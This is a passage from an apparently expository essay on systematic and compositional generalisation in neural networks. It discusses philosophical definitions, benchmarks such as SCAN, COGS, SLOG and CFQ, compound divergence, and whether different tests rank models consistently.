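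Vegner and colleagues classify Kim and Linzen's tests as requiring strong systematicity. They use a 1994 version of Hadley's scheme, in which the strong level also covers embedded clauses. In the 1992 version, a learner can reach the strong level without ever having seen an embedded clause.

### Productivity and the five tests of Hupkes and colleagues

Productivity is the ability to handle an unlimited number of sentences, including ever longer ones. English allows this because its sentences can contain other sentences. We can put "she knows that" in front of a sentence, put "he believes that" in front of the result, and so on without limit. Someone who understands only the four "loves" sentences, and works them out from their parts, is systematic without being productive. Conversely, someone might understand "John loves Mary" with any number of "she knows that"s in front of it, but not understand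 "Mary loves John".

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought people were productive, but based their argument on systematicity because their opponents could deny that anyone has an unlimited capacity. People do struggle to follow sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this to limited memory, and note that "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" is easy even though it is also built by nesting. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the same explanation may apply to some of the failures of neural networks on long inputs. If so, failing a length test doesn't show that a model lacks the rule.

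Vegner and colleagues conjecture that strong systematicity implies full productivity. This can't be true under Hadley's 1992 definition, since a learner that has only dealt with simple sentences can satisfy it.

In 2020 Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues treated systematicity and productivity as two of five aspects of compositionality, and tested each separately. They used an artificial task in which the input describes operations on a string of symbols and the output is the result, so that "reverse A B C" becomes "C B A". The five tests are:

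- Systematicity: can the model handle two operations in a row that it has met separately but never together?
- Productivity: after training on sequences of up to eight operations, can it handle nine or more?
- Substitutivity: does its answer stay the same when a synonym replaces one of the words?
- Localism: does it work out the smaller parts first, so that a part contributes the same result whatever surrounds it?
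- Overgeneralisation: if the training data contain exceptions to a rule, does the model at some stage apply the rule to them anyway, like a child who says "goed"?

A model that does well on one of these tests may not do well on another. In *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, Duneau (2025) adapted four of them to compare models based on quantum circuits with neural networks. The two kinds of model scored within 5% of each other on productivity and substitutivity, but at least 10% apart on systematicity. It is also hard to judge a test's difficulty from its name. Vegner and colleagues think that Hupkes and colleagues' systematicity test requires only weak systematicity in Hadley's sense, because most operations probably occur in most positions during training.

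### Words that can't trade places

All of this assumes we know which new combinations a learner should accept, but that is hard to determine in natural languages. "The cat is hungry", "the cat is asleep" and "the hungry cat" are all good English, but "the asleep cat" is not.

Johnson argues that such cases are everywhere. He starts from a common definition: a language is systematic if we can always replace a word in a grammatical sentence with another of the same grammatical category and the sentence stays grammatical. English fails this test with verbs, since we can say "John stowed his gear" but not "John put his gear". It also fails with adjectives, since we can say "The basket is full" but not "John is fond".

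Putting "put" and "stow" in different categories doesn't solve the problem. If we split a category every time two words behave differently, the definition can never fail, and calling a language systematic is uninformative. Johnson also argues that linguistics doesn't support categories like these. "Cook" behaves like "boil" in "the meat cooked" and like "eat" in "Mary cooked". Linguists explain this with two overlapping classes of verb. Putting "boil", "eat" and "cook" in three separate classes would leave the similarities unexplained.

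This is a good objection to the claim about languages, but a weaker one to the claim about speakers. English speakers know what "the asleep cat" would mean, even though they don't say it. Johnson himself allows that an ungrammatical sentence like "the child seems sleeping" has a clear meaning. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the claim, which covers only well-formed sentences, anyone who understands "dogs chase cars" and "cats eat mice" will also understand "cats chase cars" and "dogs eat mice". Even this version has exceptions, since someone can know what a natural disaster and a wine selection are without knowing what natural selection is.

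Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) raise a more radical objection in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*. They hold that a language is a huge network of constructions, which are patterns sensitive to context and to how often people use them. On this view, a model's failure to follow strict rules may be a human-like trait. Their examples include "the afraid boy" and "explain him the problem", which simple rules allow but speakers avoid. They also question whether a word contributes the same meaning everywhere, since "love" means something different in "mosquitoes love the girl" and "the girl loves mosquitoes".

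Kim and Linzen's tests are partly open to this criticism. One requires generalising from "Jane gave the cake to John" to "Jane gave John the cake", and whether speakers use the second pattern depends on the verb, the dialect and the context. The criticism seems a much weaker excuse for a model that can't interpret "the baby liked the hedgehog". Weissweiler and colleagues themselves accept rule-like constructions as a limiting case, and a noun's ability to be an object seems to be about as rule-like as anything in English.

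Johnson raises another problem that matters for testing. A network might accept "John shot Sue", "Sue shot John" and "John loves Sue", but reject "Sue loves John". It wouldn't have learned English, but we could say it had learned a perfectly systematic language whose words fall into different categories from those of English. With enough freedom to choose the categories, we could say this of any learner.

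### A definition of systematic generalisation

To rule this out, we have to fix the categories before the test and say which combinations count. A usable definition therefore needs four things besides the learner: the parts, the rules, the training data and the intended extension, meaning the set of new expressions to which the learning is supposed to extend. (This is a different sense of "extension" from the one in semantics, where it is what an expression picks out.)

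A learner generalises systematically, relative to these four, if it has learned the training data and gives every expression in the intended extension the meaning that the rules assign to it. The rules include the grammar and the operations that combine meanings. Every part and rule that an expression in the intended extension requires must occur in the training data, though not in that combination. Duneau calls everything that we can build from the parts and rules used in the training data the "compositional closure" of that data. The intended extension contains only expressions that are in this closure but not in the training data, and it need not contain all of them.

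In the hedgehog test, the parts are the words in Kim and Linzen's vocabulary, the rules are their grammar and its translation into formulas, and the training data are the examples they trained their model on. The intended extension is the set of sentences with "hedgehog" as object. If we replace their rule for objects with the previous section's rule, which turns hedgehogs into cats, the parts and the training data stay the same but the correct answers change. "The asleep cat" belongs to the intended extension if the test uses an artificial grammar that lets any adjective precede a noun, but not if it uses English grammar.

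The definition requires every answer to be right, but researchers normally report the percentage of right answers. A score of 80% means that the learner generalised to part of the intended extension, and it matters which part. A model that gets nearly all new objects right except after a few verbs has learned something quite different from a model whose errors are scattered at random.

Vegner and colleagues argue that we can't judge systematicity without a clear account of the parts and the training contexts in which they appeared. By that standard, Hadley's child at the zoo is a poor test case, because nobody kept a record of the sentences she had heard before she saw the otter.

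## Turning a grammar into a test by holding out combinations

Researchers avoid the problem of the child at the zoo by making up the learner's whole language. If a program writes every sentence that the learner trains on, anyone can look up which combinations it has met before. Building such a test takes six steps:

1. Fix a grammar, and give each syntactic rule a matching semantic rule, as Montague's equation requires.
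2. Generate sentences from the grammar, each with the meaning that the semantic rules assign to it.
3. Choose a combination to withhold, and take every sentence that contains it out of the training set.
4. Check that every word and rule that the withheld sentences need still occurs in training.
5. Train the learner.
6. Score its answers to the withheld sentences.

### A test with 48 sentences

We can extend the earlier "loves" fragment with the names "Sue" and "Tom" and the verbs "sees" and "helps". With four names and three verbs, there are 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 sentences, including odd ones like "Sue helps Sue". The two rules stay the same. We write the meanings as formulas, so "John sees Sue" means `sees(john, sue)`.

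We can now withhold "Sue" from object position. The 12 sentences with "Sue" as the object, made from four subjects and three verbs, become the test set, and the other 36 are for training. "Sue" is still the subject of 9 training sentences, each verb occurs in 12, and every sentence uses both rules, so the learner has had a chance to learn each piece. If we had removed "Sue" from training altogether, we would have taken out 21 sentences and failed the check, because no learner could know whom an unfamiliar name stands for.

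Here is what three learners would do with the test sentence "John sees Sue":

| Learner | What it stores | Its answer | Score on the 12 withheld sentences | Score on 12 random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | One meaning per word, one operation per rule | `sees(john, sue)` | 12 | 12 |
| Sentence memoriser | The 36 training pairs | That of a similar sentence, such as `sees(john, tom)` | 0 | 0 |
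| Position memoriser | Separate entries for each name as subject and as object | `sees(john, ...)`, with nothing to put second | 0 | 12, almost always |

A random split would almost certainly not expose the position memoriser. The memoriser could lose marks only if the 12 test sentences were exactly those with a particular name in a particular position, and only 8 of the roughly 70 billion ways to choose 12 sentences from 48 meet that condition.

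The choice of combination matters just as much. If we withhold "Sue" only after "loves", the test has four sentences, and the position memoriser gets them all right because it has an entry for "Sue" as an object from "John sees Sue". In Hadley's terms, the test now requires only weak systematicity.

The 12 test items also provide less evidence than 12 independent items would, because they all depend on whether the learner can use "Sue" as an object. A learner that gets one right will probably get the rest right too. Adding more verbs would give us more items without testing much more.

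### SCAN: commands and actions

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a test of this kind from a small language of commands. Their dataset, SCAN, has 13 words and 6 actions, and the learner has to translate each command into the actions that carry it out. The semantic rules are simple. "X twice" means doing X two times, "X and Y" means doing X and then Y, and "X after Y" means doing Y and then X. So "jump left twice after walk" becomes

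`WALK LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP`

where `LTURN` is a left turn.

The grammar produces 34 basic phrases, such as "jump", "walk left" and "turn around right". Each can stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102 phrases. A command is either one of these phrases or two joined by "and" or "after", so there are 102 + 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,910 commands.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were the standard design before the Transformer. They tried 180 variants on four splits of the data:

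| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Best average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | 16,990 commands that take up to 22 actions | 3,920 commands that take 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | "Turn left" alone, and commands without it | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | "Jump" alone, and commands without it | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

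The random split was easy. A network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right. Vegner and colleagues suspect that this split requires only weak systematicity, because even a small random sample probably contains every basic phrase in every position.

Networks scored 90.3% on the "turn left" split and 1.2% on the "jump" split, though the two appear to differ only in the word tested. Lake and Baroni attribute the gap to the outputs in the training data. The action `LTURN` also occurs in the answers to commands like "walk left", so a network sees it in many contexts even if "turn left" only occurs alone, whereas `JUMP` occurs only in the answer to "jump". The network's representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", but "jump" had no close neighbours. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so it did not apply what it had learned about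 them to "jump".

Even the 90.3% result is odd, given the errors. In a typical run, one network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". It is hard to imagine a person who understands the longer command but not the shorter one. All 45 of the network's errors were on joined commands in which one half was "turn left" or "turn left thrice".

Lake and Baroni recognised that the "jump" split might be too hard, since a network has little evidence that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking. So they added some longer "jump" commands to the training data. With 8 of them, the best network got 38.3% of the remaining "jump" commands right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. A learner that had found the rule would not improve so gradually.

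*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation, and Vegner and colleagues take from it that simple modelling tricks are enough to do well. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up to SCAN, tested networks on new arrangements of well-practised words, such as "jump around right" for a network trained on other commands containing "jump", "around" and "right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), where Hupkes and colleagues set out their five tests, networks generalised considerably better on these splits, but the follow-up still concluded that the networks had not learned compositionally.

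### COGS: a fragment of English

SCAN covers very little English grammar. For COGS, Kim and Linzen wrote a grammar whose sentence types make up 70–80% of the sentences in five collections of English text. They sampled 30,000 distinct sentences from it and used 24,000 for training, 3,000 for development and 3,000 for an ordinary test. To the training set they added 140 single words with their meanings and 15 examples introducing the words they wanted to test, such as the one sentence with "hedgehog" as its subject, for a total of 24,155 examples. The generalisation set came from separate grammars, with 1,000 sentences for each of 21 cases.

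A Transformer and two recurrent networks, all trained from scratch, scored 96–99% on the ordinary test. On the generalisation set, the Transformer scored 35%, and the recurrent networks scored 32% and 16%. Retraining from a different random start typically changed these scores by 6 to 8 points.

The averages hide enormous differences between cases. These are some of the Transformer's scores:

| Training example | Test example | Kind of case | Score |
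|---|---|---|---|
| The crocodile blessed William. | A muffin was blessed. | Lexical | 99% |
| Henry liked a cockroach. | The cockroach ate the bat. | Lexical | 87% |
| A hedgehog ate the cake. | The baby liked the hedgehog. | Lexical | 31% |
| shark (the word alone) | A shark examined the child. | Lexical | 17% |
| Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. | Structural | 0% |
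| Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced. | Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced. | Structural | 0% |

Lexical generalisation means interpreting a familiar word in a familiar structure where that word has not occurred before, as in the hedgehog case. Structural generalisation means interpreting a new arrangement of familiar structures. In the COGS training data, a phrase like "on the plate" only modifies an object, so a sentence with a modified subject has a structure that does not appear in training with any words.

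Eighteen of the 21 cases are lexical and three are structural. All three models scored between 0% and 2% on every structural case. Kim and Linzen concluded that combining structures is harder for these networks than putting a word in a new place.

The hedgehog and cockroach lexical cases both move a noun from one side of the verb to the other, but the hedgehog score is 31% and the cockroach score is 87%. Giving the models 100 introductory examples per word instead of one raised the hedgehog score to 86% and the Transformer's overall score from 35% to 63%. Making the Transformer about five times larger did not help.

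On the two nesting cases, the models ended their formulas too early in 90% of errors, so length was part of the problem. But the models also failed at three to five levels of nesting, which people can follow.

For a grammar of this size, it is hard to check by eye what the training data support. In *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework*, Maeda, Seiller and Oseki (2026) calculated this without using a trained model. They listed which words fill which roles in the COGS training data, and which roles occur together. They counted a test sentence as supported if its set of roles occurs in the training data and each of its words fills the same role there. By this strict standard, the training data support only 26% of the generalisation set, and none of the hedgehog sentences.

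Maeda and colleagues then relaxed the standard. If a word that has been an agent may also be a theme or a recipient, the figure rises to 69%, and almost all the hedgehog sentences are supported. If words of the same class are also interchangeable, it rises to 96%. The main exception is deeply nested phrases like "in the bottle on the table on the floor", where it stays at 22%. So even when every word and rule occurs in training, the learner still has to treat certain positions or words as equivalent. The researchers chose these equivalences by hand, and whether it is fair to expect a model to find them is disputed.

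### SLOG: seventeen structural cases

A model can score about 86% on COGS while getting every structural item wrong. By 2023 the best published score for a Transformer trained from scratch had risen to 81%, but that model still scored 0% on the structural cases.

*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) therefore tests only structural cases. It keeps the three from COGS and adds fourteen. Six of the seventeen vary the depth of nesting, and four put modified noun phrases in new roles. Two have new gaps, as in "the cat that Emma gave a cake to", where "the cat" belongs after "to". The last five are new kinds of question. *SLOG* has 32,755 training examples and 1,000 test sentences per case. Its scoring ignores the order of the formula's parts and the names of its variables, which raised the score of the pretrained model T5 from 23.4% to 40.6%.

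The training data contain the pieces of each new structure in the test. For example, they include relative clauses on direct objects ("Noah saw the cat that froze") and simple questions ("What did Emma see?"). The test sentences use relative clauses on subjects and questions about more complicated sentences.

Li and colleagues tested a Transformer trained from scratch and two pretrained ones, T5 and LLaMA, which they fine-tuned. They also tested AM-Parser, a system with grammatical structure built in.

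| Test sentence | From scratch | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted to sleep? | 97.1% | 98.1% | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| The cake on the table burned. | 0.0% | 0.8% | 28.9% | 57.6% |
| Sentences with "that" clauses nested 5 to 12 deep | 0.9% | 5.3% | 12.1% | 100.0% |
| Noah saw the cat that Emma gave a cake to. | 4.7% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| What did Emma say that the cat found? | 4.9% | 24.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
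| All 17 cases | 27.1% | 40.6% | 40.1% | 70.8% |

The nesting cases separate depth from length better than those in COGS. The training sentences have up to two levels of nesting, or four, but never three, so a model can be tested on an unfamiliar depth in sentences no longer than those it trained on. All the systems got at least 93% of sentences with three nested prepositional phrases right. But the Transformer trained from scratch got none right when the nesting was in the middle of the sentence, as in "John ate the cake that the baker that the girl that Tom knew liked made". At greater depths, no Transformer produced a correct formula longer than the longest one in its training data. Even below that length, the Transformers scored only 29% to 46% on deeply nested prepositional phrases, which suggests that depth causes errors as well as length.

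Some of the errors look as if they follow a rule. In "A cat on the mat froze", the Transformers often marked the mat as the thing that froze, because "mat" is the noun nearest the verb. In "Emma gave a fish to the cat on the mat", they often marked the fish, not the cat, as being on the mat. Li and colleagues point out that this second error fits a rule that attaches "on the mat" to whatever noun phrase comes right after the verb. Like the earlier rule that turned hedgehogs into cats, which was invented to make a philosophical point, this rule is compatible with the training sentences.

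### Parsers with structure built in

AM-Parser first uses a neural network to give each word a type, which determines what the word can combine with. It then assembles the meaning of the sentence with fixed algebraic operations. These operations are the same at any depth, so the parser can handle nesting once the types are right.

The fixed operations also limit what the system can do. In "What did Ava say that the cat saw?", the link between "what" and "saw" crosses the main verb. The version of AM-Parser that Li and colleagues used can't represent crossing links, and it got every question of this kind wrong.

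*On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) replaced AM-Parser's types with types that include direction. A transitive verb's type, for instance, requires a subject on its left and an object on its right, whereas AM-Parser's operations apply regardless of which side each is on. With the same pretrained network, BERT-base, Wei's system scored 75.9% against AM-Parser's 70.8%. With the stronger DeBERTa-v3-large, it reached 90.7%.

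The BERT-base version beat AM-Parser by an average of 30 points on the five cases that move a modifier or a gap, but lost by an average of 32 points on the six nesting cases. We would expect this pattern if the gains came from direction, though the two systems also differ in other ways, including how they are trained. The stronger pretrained network made up much of the loss on nesting.

Wei designed 26 types by hand to cover every construction in COGS and SLOG, including those in the test sentences, so these scores don't show that a system can discover structure for itself. The improvement from 75.9% to 90.7% came from a better pretrained network, with the grammar unchanged. A fair reading is that a system generalises well to new structures if someone gives it suitable categories and it can recognise which one each word belongs to.

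Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, tested a system that still learns from hand-designed types but has to learn how to combine them. It scored 67.3% overall, with 100% on 11 of the 17 cases and 0% on several others. The scores in between also combined total success on some patterns with total failure on others. For example, the system scored 41.4% on questions with modified noun phrases. When Wei divided these 1,000 questions into ten finer patterns, the system got every question right in six patterns and every question wrong in the other four.

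Wei attributes the failures on questions to a lack of any questions in the training data, but Li and colleagues list "What did Emma see?" among SLOG's training examples. The all-or-nothing pattern still shows that a score of 41% on a case can mean complete mastery of part of it.

### Does the gap come from the network or the data?

*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) attributes the poor structural generalisation seen on COGS and SLOG to the training data rather than to the Transformers themselves. COGS has about 400 common nouns, which give a model plenty of evidence that nouns are interchangeable. But it has only three ways of building a noun phrase (a name, an article with a noun, and a noun with a prepositional phrase), so the model gets little evidence that noun phrases are interchangeable whatever is inside them.

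They tested this on the COGS case that moves a modifier from the object to the subject. Starting from a version of the original data, they added other kinds of noun phrase step by step, and never a subject with a prepositional phrase:

| Training data | Transformer's score on modified subjects |
|---|---|
| Original kinds of noun phrase | 1.7% |
| + phrases like "a dog eating a bone" as subjects | 6.2% |
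| + the same phrases as objects | 16.8% |
| + adjectives | 26.0% |
| + relative clauses | 55.4% |
| + plurals | 69.3% |
| + more verb tenses | 73.3% |
| + two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

Two details support their explanation. The 1.7% comes from a training set they had enlarged with more sentences of the old kinds, so the amount of data can't account for the rise. Adding verb tenses, which doesn't make noun phrases more varied, changed the result by an amount well within the variation between runs.

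Moisio and colleagues then compared lexical and structural generalisation in 120 variants of SCAN. They withheld a verb or one of two kinds of larger structure from training, except in one simple example, and varied how many others of the same kind the training data contained. With few of these, scores were around 0–3% in all three tests. With many, they rose to roughly 60–90%, and the structural tests were no harder than the lexical one. Even the score on "jump" rose from 3% with 10 extra made-up verbs in the training data to 93% with 90.

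This is strong evidence against the idea that Transformers can't generalise to new structures. Vegner and colleagues report that the same models do much better on structural cases in ReCOGS, a revision of COGS with different formulas, so some of the original gap also came from the notation. But the natural additions to COGS only raised the score to 73%, and only artificial noun phrases brought it above 90%. Moisio and colleagues think the gap is probably insignificant for Transformers trained on real text, which has many more kinds of noun phrase than their data, but they did not test this.

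Their results also suggest that these networks need many examples of a category before they treat a new member like the old ones. The original SCAN has three other verbs that behave like "jump", which was too few. The 48-sentence language also has three names besides "Sue", so a small Transformer trained on it would probably fail as well.

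## Measuring how new the combinations are, and whether different tests agree

Lake and Baroni's networks did far worse on SCAN's "jump" split than on its "turn left" split. Both splits were chosen by hand, so we have no measure of how much newer the "jump" commands were. We can run the same model on both splits and on the hedgehog test, but its scores will depend on the notation, the vocabulary and the amount of training data as well as on how new the combinations are.

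Hand-picked splits also make word frequencies differ between the training and test sets. In the 48-sentence language, withholding "Sue" as an object leaves "Sue" in 9 of the 72 name positions in the training set, but in 15 of the 24 in the test set. The imbalance is far greater in COGS, where "hedgehog" occurs in one training sentence and in all 1,000 test sentences of its case. A model may fail on those sentences because the combination is new, or because it has had hardly any training on the word.

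### Atoms and compounds

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to control the frequencies of both the basic parts of the examples, called atoms, and the combinations of those parts, called compounds. The paper argues that in a good split, atoms are about equally frequent in training and test, while the frequencies of compounds are as different as possible.

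They measure the difference between two sets of frequencies with this formula:

`divergence = 1 − Σ p^a × q^(1−a)`

Here `p` is an item's share of the training set and `q` is its share of the test set. We compute the product for every atom (or every compound) and add up the results, as `Σ` indicates. If every item has the same share in both sets, the sum is 1 and the divergence is 0. If the sets have no items in common, every product is 0 and the divergence is 1.

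The exponent `a` is 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. An exponent of 0.5 weights the training and test sets equally, which suits atoms because the aim is to make their frequencies match. For compounds, Keysers and colleagues thought it more important whether a combination occurs in training at all than whether it is equally common in both sets. An exponent of 0.1 reflects this because it turns a training share of 0.5 into 0.93 and a share of 0.01 into 0.63, but leaves a share of 0 at 0.

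Suppose we have two verbs, "liked" and "saw", and two objects, "the hedgehog" and "the cat". Here are two ways of dividing up the four pairs:

| Pair | Split A, training | Split A, test | Split B, training | Split B, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| liked the hedgehog | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| saw the cat | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| liked the cat | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| saw the hedgehog | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

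Each verb and each object makes up half of its column in every set, so the atom divergence is 0 in both splits. In split A, no pair occurs in both sets, so the compound divergence is 1. In split B, the first two pairs each contribute 0.45^0.1 × 0.05^0.9, or about 0.062, and the other two each contribute 0.05^0.1 × 0.45^0.9, or about 0.361. The sum is about 0.85, so the compound divergence is about 0.15. The frequencies are still very different, but the learner has seen every pair. With an exponent of 0.5, the compound divergence would have been 0.40.

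The smaller exponent also makes the compound divergence depend on which set is used for training and which for testing. If we train on all four pairs equally and test on two of them, the divergence is 0.07, because every test pair also appears in training. If we train on those two and test on all four, it is 0.46. An exponent of 0.5 would give 0.29 in both cases.

But compound divergence doesn't show what kind of generalisation a test requires. Split A has the highest possible value, but every word in its test set has occurred in the same position in training. The position memoriser from the previous section could pass Split A if it had learned which symbol in the formulas comes from which word. It gets nothing right when we withhold "Sue" as an object. Yet that test has a compound divergence of only 0.5 if we count subject–verb and verb–object pairs as the compounds, because all its verb–object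 pairs are new but its subject–verb pairs are as frequent in training as in the test.

### CFQ

Keysers and colleagues applied their method to a new dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ). It has 239,357 English questions about films, companies and people, such as "Which costume designer of E.T. married Mannequin's cinematographer?" The task is to translate each question into a query that a computer can run on Freebase, a public database of facts. Placeholders stand in for the names, so that "Was M0 a screenwriter" becomes

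`select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}`

A program generated the questions and recorded which rules it used for each. These rules are the atoms, and there are 443 of them, compared with 38 for SCAN. The compounds are combinations of rules that the program applied together in a question.

A second program makes the split. It starts with empty training and test sets and adds questions one at a time, choosing each to keep the two divergences close to their targets. Sometimes it removes a question to avoid getting stuck. Keysers and colleagues made three splits with the highest compound divergence they could reach, about 0.7, while holding atom divergence to about 0.02.

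Splits chosen by hand scored much lower on this scale. Testing only on questions with longer queries than those in training gave a compound divergence of 0.18. A split in which no question pattern appeared in both training and test gave only 0.005, hardly more than a random split.

Keysers and colleagues trained a Transformer, a variant of it and a recurrent network from scratch on about 96,000 questions. The models scored 97–99% on a random split and averaged 15–19% on the three high-divergence splits. A common error was to leave out part of the question. For example, the best system ignored "female" in "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?"

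The researchers also made splits with intermediate divergences, and accuracy fell as compound divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while differences in length accounted for only 11–22%. They concluded that compound divergence seemed to capture the core difficulty for these networks. *-CFQ* (2020) reports the same relationship for architectures designed for compositional generalisation. These results are from 2019 and 2020, when systems were much weaker than today's.

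### Equal divergence, unequal difficulty

Even in the original study, compound divergence alone did not determine how hard a split was. The three high-divergence splits all had compound divergences between 0.69 and 0.72, but the three networks scored 29–37% on the first and averaged 15–19% across all three, so they must have done much worse on the other two.

*Compositional Generalization in Dependency Parsing* (2021) found the same problem when the task was instead to identify the grammatical relations between words in CFQ questions. The parser was almost perfect on a random split and generally got worse as compound divergence rose. But it did better on every split with a target divergence of 0.4 than on those at 0.2 and 0.3, and it did poorly on different high-divergence splits than a semantic parser did.

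Moisio and colleagues found the opposite relationship. As they added made-up verbs and structures to SCAN's training data without changing the test, accuracy and compound divergence rose together, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.96. They concluded that compound divergence is "too vague" to be a general method for assessing splits.

This can happen because the made-up words take up part of the training set but never occur in the test set, which increases the divergence under the formula even as the extra variety helps the model. However, the atoms also diverge. If half of the atoms in training never occur in the test, the atom divergence is at least 0.29, far above the 0.02 that Keysers and colleagues allow. Moisio and colleagues' result is therefore not a direct counterexample to the original method. It does show that compound divergence alone doesn't measure difficulty, because the same increase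 can come from making the test less familiar or the training more varied.

Performance may also depend on "composition equivalences", which are roughly cases where different combinations of operations have the same effect. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) trained models on some combinations and tested them on unseen ones. Accuracy rose with the share of equivalences that the training and test sets had in common. On one benchmark, the models learned the training combinations but stayed at 0% on new ones throughout training. Atom and compound frequencies do not measure these equivalences.

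### Questions written by people

The original method requires a record of the rules that generated each example, and questions written by people don't come with one. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (Shaw, Chang and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by using only the formal queries. In a query about rivers, `longest` and `river` are atoms and `longest(river)` is a compound. The rule for atoms is looser than in CFQ, because each atom needs to occur only once in training.

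They applied this to GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography, and Spider, a set of questions to be translated into database queries. They then fine-tuned T5-Base, which has 220 million weights:

| Dataset | Split | Compound divergence | Test questions with an atom missing from training | T5-Base accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery | Random | 0.03 | 1.4% | 91.1% |
| GeoQuery | New query patterns | 0.07 | 0.9% | 87.0% |
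| GeoQuery | Longer examples | 0.17 | 4.3% | 39.1% |
| GeoQuery | Maximum divergence | 0.19 | 0% | 54.3% |
| Spider | Random | 0.03 | 6.2% | 82.0% |
| Spider | New query patterns | 0.08 | 30.3% | 59.2% |
| Spider | Longer examples | 0.08 | 27.4% | 49.0% |
| Spider | Maximum divergence | 0.18 | 0% | 60.9% |

The maximum divergences are far below CFQ's 0.7, but Shaw and colleagues define compounds differently, so the figures are not directly comparable. The length split was the hardest for T5 in both datasets, despite having a lower divergence than the maximum-divergence split. On Spider, the maximum-divergence split had more than twice the divergence of the query-pattern split but was about equally hard. This is partly because many questions in the query-pattern split contain an atom missing from training. T5 got 53.9% of those right and 61.6% of the others.

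Rare atoms cause errors even when every atom in the test set also appears in training. On GeoQuery's maximum-divergence split, 53% of T5's wrong answers were to questions whose correct query contained an atom that occurred in only one training example. T5 may have got some of these wrong because it had not learned a word, a problem Keysers and colleagues had tried to rule out by matching atom frequencies.

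Shaw and colleagues also found that doing well on SCAN was a poor guide to doing well on GeoQuery. CGPS, a network designed for compositional generalisation, scored 20.3% on SCAN's length split, against 14.4% for T5-Base, but only 9.3% on GeoQuery's length split, against 39.1% for T5-Base. Their own grammar-based parser scored 100% on all four SCAN splits they tried. On GeoQuery's maximum-divergence split it produced an answer for only 43.7% of the questions, although 94.1% of those answers were right. The parser could combine the rules it had found, but it couldn't find enough rules to cover the ways people phrase things.

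### Do the tests rank models alike?

If these tests all measure the same ability, a model that beats another on one test should usually beat it on the others. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) checked this with six systems on 18 splits of SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider. The systems were two pretrained models (T5 and BART), three ordinary networks trained from scratch, and a parser designed for compositional tasks.

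They compared rankings using Kendall's tau. Six systems make 15 pairs, and two tests agree on a pair if they rank the same system higher. Tau is the difference between the number of agreements and the number of disagreements, divided by 15. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The average tau between different splits was 0.22. If there are no ties, this means that two splits rank about 61% of the pairs of systems in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the disagreement comes from randomness in training. When Sun and colleagues retrained the systems from different random starts, the tau between a split and itself was only 0.76, but 0.22 is still far below that. They counted 0.7 as high agreement, and only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached it.

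Tests of generalisation can disagree about the same model. BART scored 78.6% on the COGS generalisation set, close to T5's 82.9%, but on SCAN's "jump" split it scored 0.4% and T5 scored 95.0%. The "jump" result alone would suggest that BART cannot generalise at all, yet on COGS it looks similar to T5.

Differences between the abilities tested, like those between Hupkes and colleagues' five tests, don't seem to explain these disagreements. If they did, splits made in the same way should agree, even on different datasets. Their rankings had an average correlation of only 0.32, slightly less than the 0.38 for splits made in different ways from the same dataset. For the four length splits the average was 0.16, and the correlation between SCAN's and GeoQuery's rankings was slightly negative.

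Where the sentences came from mattered more. Average agreement was 0.54 among splits of the two human-written datasets, 0.22 among splits of the two artificial ones, and 0.19 between artificial and human-written splits. Even when Sun and colleagues replaced words with nonsense strings and kept the combinations to learn the same, the new version of a split agreed with the original at between 0.23 and 0.69.

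These figures are rough because each is based on only six systems. On "jump", five of the six scored below half a percent, so their order is probably due to chance. Sun and colleagues checked whether very high or very low scores explained the disagreements, but found almost no relationship between how well the systems did on two splits and how closely the splits agreed. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every split measures a single, general ability to combine parts.

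### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have the same problem with personality questionnaires, because nobody can observe a trait like openness directly. They ask about a test's construct validity, which is how well it measures the property it is said to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains two common checks using mathematics tests. A model that is above average on one mathematics test should usually be above average on another, which is convergent validity. The two tests should also agree more with each other than either does with a geography quiz, which is discriminant validity. Without the second check, we might mistake a general tendency to do well on benchmarks for mathematical ability.

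Sun and colleagues' low agreement figures show a failure of convergent validity, since tests of the same ability should rank models similarly. Their few high figures aren't reassuring either, because five of the ten closest pairs consist of an ordinary split and one designed to test compositional generalisation. For example, GeoQuery's standard split and Spider's query-pattern split agree at 0.84. If a compositional split ranks models much as an ordinary one does, its ranking is weak evidence of a separate ability.

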